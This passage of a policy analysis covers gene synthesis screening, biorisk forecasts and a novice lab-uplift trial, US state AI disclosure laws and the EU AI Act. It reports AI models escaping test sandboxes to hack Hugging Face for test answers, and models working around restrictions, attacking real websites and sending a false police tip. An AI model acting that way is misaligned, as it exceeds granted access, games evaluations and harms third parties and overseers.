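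Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, address the subject. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August 2026 and pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

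NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills early in the next Congress. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences.

Mandatory gene synthesis screening has better political prospects than most federal AI rules. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) calls screening one of the few issues with real bipartisan momentum. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) announced an open letter supporting a screening law. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American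 DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers' support is more informative than the AI executives' because manufacturers would have to do the screening, though they would also gain if a law imposed the same costs on less careful competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock, limited jurisdiction and the risk of industry capturing the rules among the policy's challenges. It also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty.

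### What forecasters expect the measures to achieve

The main estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies responded. The table gives the median expert's answers.

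| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No stated change | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

The demanding package in the last row requires frontier models to be closed, so that nobody can download their parameters, and to have safeguards against jailbreaks. It also requires major economies to make DNA suppliers screen every customer and order. NSTM-6 binds only federally funded buyers in one country, so it cannot account for the whole drop from 1.25% to 0.4%.

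Dividing the drop between safeguards and screening also requires further assumptions. If each measure removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, that fraction must be about 43% for the two together to lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The first measure adopted would then lower the risk by 0.54 percentage points and the second by only 0.31. A government that already has strong screening should therefore expect a smaller reduction from model safeguards than a government with no screening, and the same applies to adding screening where safeguards are already strong.

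The whole package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since each epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people, this prevents at least 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year. But this figure assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. If that scenario has a 10% chance, it adds only 85 to the expected deaths prevented each year. At an illustrative $10 million per prevented death, the package breaks even at a cost of $8.5 billion a year if the scenario is certain, and $850 million if it has a 10% chance.

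Both figures are lower bounds on deaths within the scenario. The figures would be ten times higher if the average epidemic above the threshold killed a million people. The 10% case also leaves out any benefit the package would have if AI never became so helpful.

Subtracting one median from another can badly misstate what the experts believe about a policy. The following three experts are invented, but their medians match those in the study.

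| Expert | Without the package | With the package | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Second | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Third | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The two medians differ by 0.85 points, but the median reduction the three experts expect is only 0.1 points. The average reduction is 1.68 points, because the third expert expects the package to remove a very large risk. Depending on which figure an analyst uses, the estimate could be 100, 850 or 1,680 expected deaths prevented a year. To calculate this from a panel's answers, an analyst needs to know the reduction each expert expects and must decide how to weight extreme answers.

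AI had already met the condition in the second row of the study's table. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. When the institute surveyed a new panel later in 2025, after this result, the median estimate of yearly risk was again 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that the second row would imply.

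The new panel included different people, which may explain some of the gap. The first panel may also have assumed that a model able to pass the test would be just as useful in a laboratory. A conditional forecast depends on everything the forecaster expects to accompany the stated event, so it no longer applies if the event happens without those other changes.

### A laboratory trial with novices

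The new panel's main task was to predict the result of a trial that tested this assumption directly. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

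Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

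Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is about 0.25 to 2.6.

The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

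Participants had particular trouble assembling DNA, because the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

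The trial was large for its kind but too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups when so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

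Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board. The forum's members sell AI models, so they benefit from a reassuring result. But Active Site registered its main outcome before participants started work, which left it little room to choose a convenient measure afterwards.

### How the forecasters responded

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from the institute's new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded, but only four did. Although the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, it is strong evidence against the large one that forecasters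 expected.

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, so the gap between the groups is uncertain. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the first study's headline figures, which were the median answers of biology and biosecurity experts. The superforecasters in that study, however, gave similar answers.

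After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey defined such an outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and it included laboratory accidents, so its figures are not directly comparable with the first study's.

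The small revision makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, as in Righetti's model. The forecasters estimated that the risk would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Some of the later agreement reflects the trial, but some may come from the forecasters seeing one another's estimates, as in a Delphi study.

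### Tests at a computer

Trials without laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

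This study had 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so its result depends heavily on a few people. But the contrast with the Active Site trial is probably real. Choosing the correct answer about a failed experiment is a different skill from keeping cells alive for weeks. A novice at a computer can also copy a model's answer without understanding it, while lab work requires noticing when the advice is wrong.

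Less reassuringly, Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so people who learned to use the same models better could gain more. In addition, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure comes from 2025 models and reflects users' impressions, not whether anyone obtained dangerous instructions. Even so, it is a poor sign for a policy that relies on safeguards alone.

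There is less evidence on people who already have training. Hong and colleagues cite recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster, and suggest that experts benefit more because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Demonstrations usually lack a comparison group, so they show that such help is possible but not how large it is.

### What the null result means for present risk

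*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, called for realistic, controlled studies to replace loosely designed assessments. Active Site's study met most of these criteria, and its result supports the sceptics on one important point. In the summer of 2025, AI models that scored highly on biology tests did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Anyone who had quadrupled their estimate of the risk because of computer-based tests should have lowered it.

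The result is a much weaker guide to the risk in December 2026, because all these trials used models from 2025. Some of the participants' problems may last longer than others. Sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are physical skills, which a better chatbot may not teach much faster. Incorrect DNA sequences are model errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make significantly fewer of them. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

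Forecasters expect slow change. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If they are right, the scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza is remote, and even a 10% chance may be too high. But forecasters have underestimated progress on written tests and overestimated success in the laboratory. Repeating the study with current models would be more informative than surveying forecasters again.

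The trial also left out steps that matter for an attack. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory, materials and ready-made DNA, so the trial cannot show whether AI helps people acquire them, and acquisition is the step where screening acts. Participants worked part-time for eight weeks, and a determined person might spend longer. Novices may also be the wrong group to worry about most, since a biology graduate who lacks one or two skills could gain more from a model than a beginner who lacks all of them.

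Developers have adopted safeguards without waiting for trials of this size. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal trials with novices found that its models gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Acting on such limited evidence is defensible when a company can relax a safeguard later. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. A company that waited for each result would be choosing safeguards for models it had already replaced.

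Doubts about uplift weaken the case for model safeguards more than the case for screening. If AI gives attackers no extra help, safeguards prevent no attacks and still inconvenience legitimate researchers, while screening still stops some people who never used AI. If the yearly risk is 0.2%, the forecasters' revised median, and universal screening removes a quarter of it, screening would prevent at least 50 expected deaths a year without any uplift from AI. A quarter may be too generous, since some of the 0.2% comes from laboratory accidents that screening would rarely prevent. Even so, extending screening to private buyers does not have to wait for a trial with newer models.

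## Disclosure and incident reporting laws in California and New York

Disclosure laws reduce harm only if someone acts on what developers reveal, whereas gene synthesis screening directly blocks a step in one kind of attack. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 offer an early test of how much these laws get developers to disclose.

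### Who the laws cover and what they require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law (text at GovBuddy's *SB 53*) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a limit known as a compute threshold. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

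New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shares most of California's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law has lower fines than earlier drafts and omits their third-party audits and whistleblower protection.

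Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which criminals closely direct the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

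Information does not count if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. This rule measures marginal risk against a fixed baseline. A developer can cite a textbook as the existing source but not a rival's model, which avoids the problem of companies basing their safeguards on one another's.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. California asks developers to describe how they approach these subjects, while New York asks them to describe in detail how they handle them. Neither state sets a minimum level of safety. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic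 risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

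| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
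| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

California forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

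Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines in the table, and the fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the laws set no such fine for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large.

### The case for disclosure

Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 adopts key elements of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 statement that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments impose burdensome rules. The California report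 treats simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harms. It notes that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

The laws address a lack of public information about AI developers. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

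Disclosure might reduce harm partly through public pressure. If companies describe their safety practices in comparable terms, journalists and researchers can identify the weakest, and customers can switch to a competitor. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", but that depends on customers caring about safety, and a business choosing a coding assistant may care more about price.

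Officials can also use what they learn to decide whether stricter rules are needed, but incident reports are of little use without staff who can interpret them. The federal cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years receiving and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though it will hear from many more companies than the state offices will.

The laws make a company's own safety promises legally binding. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked mainly embarrassment, but now California can fine it.

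The benefits do not have to be large to justify the cost. If compliance and enforcement cost $50 million a year in total (an invented figure) and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the laws break even if they lower its yearly probability by 0.005 percentage points. That is 0.5% of the risk if the baseline is 1% a year, and 5% if the baseline is 0.1%. No one has shown that disclosure reduces risk even this much, but a rule that delays or blocks models would need a far larger reduction to break even.

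The strongest legal objection concerns free speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, US courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if it requires only undisputed facts and does not impose an undue burden. A model's release date easily meets that standard. A company's assessment of its own catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, so the requirement to disclose it may be more open to challenge.

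### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

The California report relies heavily on three historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community, and its weak security persisted after millions of strangers joined. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day.

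Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil firms. They also acknowledge that AI crosses borders more easily than cigarettes do, and that individuals can't opt out of its effects on society.

The analogies support disclosure less well than they first appear to. According to the report, the oil companies' projections matched those of independent academics, and researchers had identified the internet's weaknesses years before 1988. In both cases the important facts were available, and governments did not act on them. Disclosure would have made it harder for oil companies to deny the science, but it would not have made any networks secure. The report also concludes from the tobacco case that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. SB 53 requires a developer to say how it approaches the use of outside assessors,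 but doesn't require it to hire any.

In one respect the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for tobacco, because outsiders cannot study a model that its developer has not released. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers among smokers without the manufacturers' help. But tobacco companies were hiding what they already knew, while AI developers often don't know what their models will do and so cannot disclose it.

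### What the published frameworks contain

The effect of these laws depends largely on companies' safety frameworks, since these are the promises the states can enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The median overall score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

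These scores look worse than they are because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer benchmark is what AI companies have shown they can do, and a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, used 37 indicators to gather evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies by letter in six areas, including safety frameworks. Five companies appear in both assessments.

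| Company | SaferAI framework score | Institute's framework grade | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two assessments rank the frameworks almost identically, but this is weak confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The overall grades are less relevant to disclosure because they also cover matters such as military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

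All twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Most companies described major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so companies have a reason to remove any promise they might fail to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited their competitors' behaviour, and there is no evidence that SB 53 was the cause. The law does at least require companies to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. SaferAI had found that some earlier revisions weakened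 commitments without a clear justification.

Both assessments rely largely on what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. A company may take precautions it never writes down, or break commitments it has published. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Fines could discourage this, but only if someone outside the company can tell that it has broken a promise.

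### The incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

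OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw models getting forbidden internet access, but the company still did not understand the significance of this when it responded to a related security problem on 5 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. It published a technical report on 26 August, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

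SB 53 was in force throughout, but it is doubtful that it required a report. OpenAI described no deaths or injuries and no losses near $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident, deception to get around controls. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but a court might not regard exploiting a software flaw as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could also argue that the behaviour arose in a hacking test, although the test was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not an escape from the company's own network. Lawyers could disagree about whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

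If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it to California. Under New York's rule, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement before either date. The statement does not mention a report to state officials, but that does not show whether OpenAI filed one, because California keeps such reports confidential.

The law's other duties also fit this case poorly. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and OpenAI said the more capable of the models involved was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Officials might have learned of the danger from a quarterly summary on internal use if OpenAI had assessed that risk.

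Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. Since the models were acting on false information from their developer, the deception clause hardly applies.

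On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

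Neither law would have required a report of the false tip, which injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not exceed the compute threshold. A shorter deadline would not have reduced the delay in discovering the tip, because California's 15 days begin only when a developer discovers an incident. To reduce that delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their models' actions during tests.

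No law required a report on the forbidden internet access in late May, but that report would have been the most useful one. It would have reached officials weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might not have known what to do with it, but writing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to explain the problem to senior staff. The California report recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable events, because broad lists can overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and then revising the list as officials learn. New York's office must recommend updates to its law every year, but California's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, so nobody there has a duty to reconsider what counts as an incident.

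California's first official summary of incident reports is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals. A total of zero could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that companies did not report them, or that the law's definition excluded those that did occur.

### Leniency for companies that report

Companies may hesitate to report incidents that could be used against them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, says AI firms often disclosed the year's breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

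The White House's AI task force discussed this problem on 12 November 2026. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The group also considered how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin describes this protection as meant for the operators, so it would not automatically cover the developer whose model carried out the attack. A 2015 law that lets businesses share information about cyber threats expires in December 2026, which makes new protection more urgent.

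Extending leniency to AI developers would address a weakness in the state laws. A company that reports an incident may face a $1 million fine if the incident shows that it broke its own safety framework. If it doesn't report the incident and officials find out, it may face a second $1 million fine for failing to report. With a 10% chance of discovery, the company's expected fines are $200,000 if it stays silent and $1 million if it reports. Reporting leads to lower expected fines only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If regulators waived the first fine for companies that reported promptly, reporting would lead to lower expected fines at any chance of discovery.

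Aviation is the usual precedent for incident reporting. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, and Bommasani and colleagues note that US aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity to encourage people to come forward. They also cite low reporting rates for adverse vaccine reactions, even where reporting is mandatory, as a sign that a legal duty may not be enough. But aviation reports come from many pilots and airlines, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. An anonymous report about one of these companies may be easy to trace, which would make a promise of confidentiality less reassuring.

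The case against leniency is that it weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. A company that expects forgiveness may spend less on containment and file a report whenever something escapes. Good faith is also hard for officials to judge. OpenAI had evidence in May that it did not understand until July, and an official would have to decide whether that was an honest failure or careless management. Leniency also cannot remove the commercial cost of bad publicity, which may deter companies from reporting far more than a $1 million fine.

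A limited version would meet some of these objections. Regulators could waive fines for a first failure that a company reports within days, but not for concealment, repeated failures or serious harm. They could also offer this protection for near misses that no law requires companies to report, and would give up little, since they would probably never hear of these near misses otherwise.

A federal reporting standard could also replace part of the state systems without a new act of Congress. Both states can let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules if it is at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports. A more lenient federal standard might not qualify, and developers would then have to report under both systems unless Congress pre-empted the state laws.

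## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers than the California and New York laws do. Developers of the most capable models must reduce the risks they find as well as describe them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to examine those models and fine their developers.

### What the Act requires

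The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, have further duties. The Commission's examples of such risk include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

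Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which contains four duties for these companies. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. They must also protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

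A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law. A cyberattack could therefore count as one in Europe even if it caused far less damage than the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable or which tests a company should run. A Code of Practice fills in some of this detail. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*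 reports that Meta refused to sign, though the four duties still apply to it.

Signatories' central commitment under the Code, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and continue developing or using a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They also tell the AI Office how they use the model, including any use in developing other models. Each company first judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable, so the commitment is only as strict as the company's own criteria unless the AI Office challenges them.

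The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, the European maximum is at least fifteen times California's. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

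Before fining a company, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself and demand specific changes. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's access to the EU market. A company that withholds information or blocks an evaluation commits a separate offence, a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web. This is a real change from before August, when the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic agreed only in June.

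### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

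A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would exceed it.

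In its guidelines on the rules, the European Commission (2025) describes an estimate of this kind, based on the model's architecture, and another based on hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or an estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, roughly half its advertised peak.

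Only the company knows what fraction of their peak speed its chips reached during training. If they ran at 50% and an outsider assumed 40%, the outsider would estimate 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25, and would wrongly conclude that it fell below the 10^25 threshold.

### Why training compute is an imperfect guide to capability

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows that training compute can be only loosely related to what a model can do. R1 was built from an earlier model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, a third of the European threshold.

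DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised an experimental version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company later reported that all the extra training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what the earlier model had taken. The Act counts such training towards a model's total computation, but 5% more brings a model only slightly closer to the threshold.

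Computation at the time of use does not count toward the training total. When DeepSeek had the experimental version answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This added nothing to the training total because the parameters did not change. A user with enough chips can therefore get better results from a model than one would expect from its training compute.

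Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, weakens the link further because it can give a small model much of the ability that a far larger training effort produced. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models. One was a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then scored 72.6% on the same competition. When DeepSeek trained that model with reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47.0%. If each example had 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), training the model on all of them once would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than 0.01% of the threshold.

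These are scores in mathematics, and they don't show that a distilled model would be equally good at planning a cyberattack. The threshold is also practical, because a company can calculate compute before it trains a model but can test capabilities only afterwards. It is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but the Commission's power to designate smaller models is important because the threshold is a poor guide to which models are safe to ignore.

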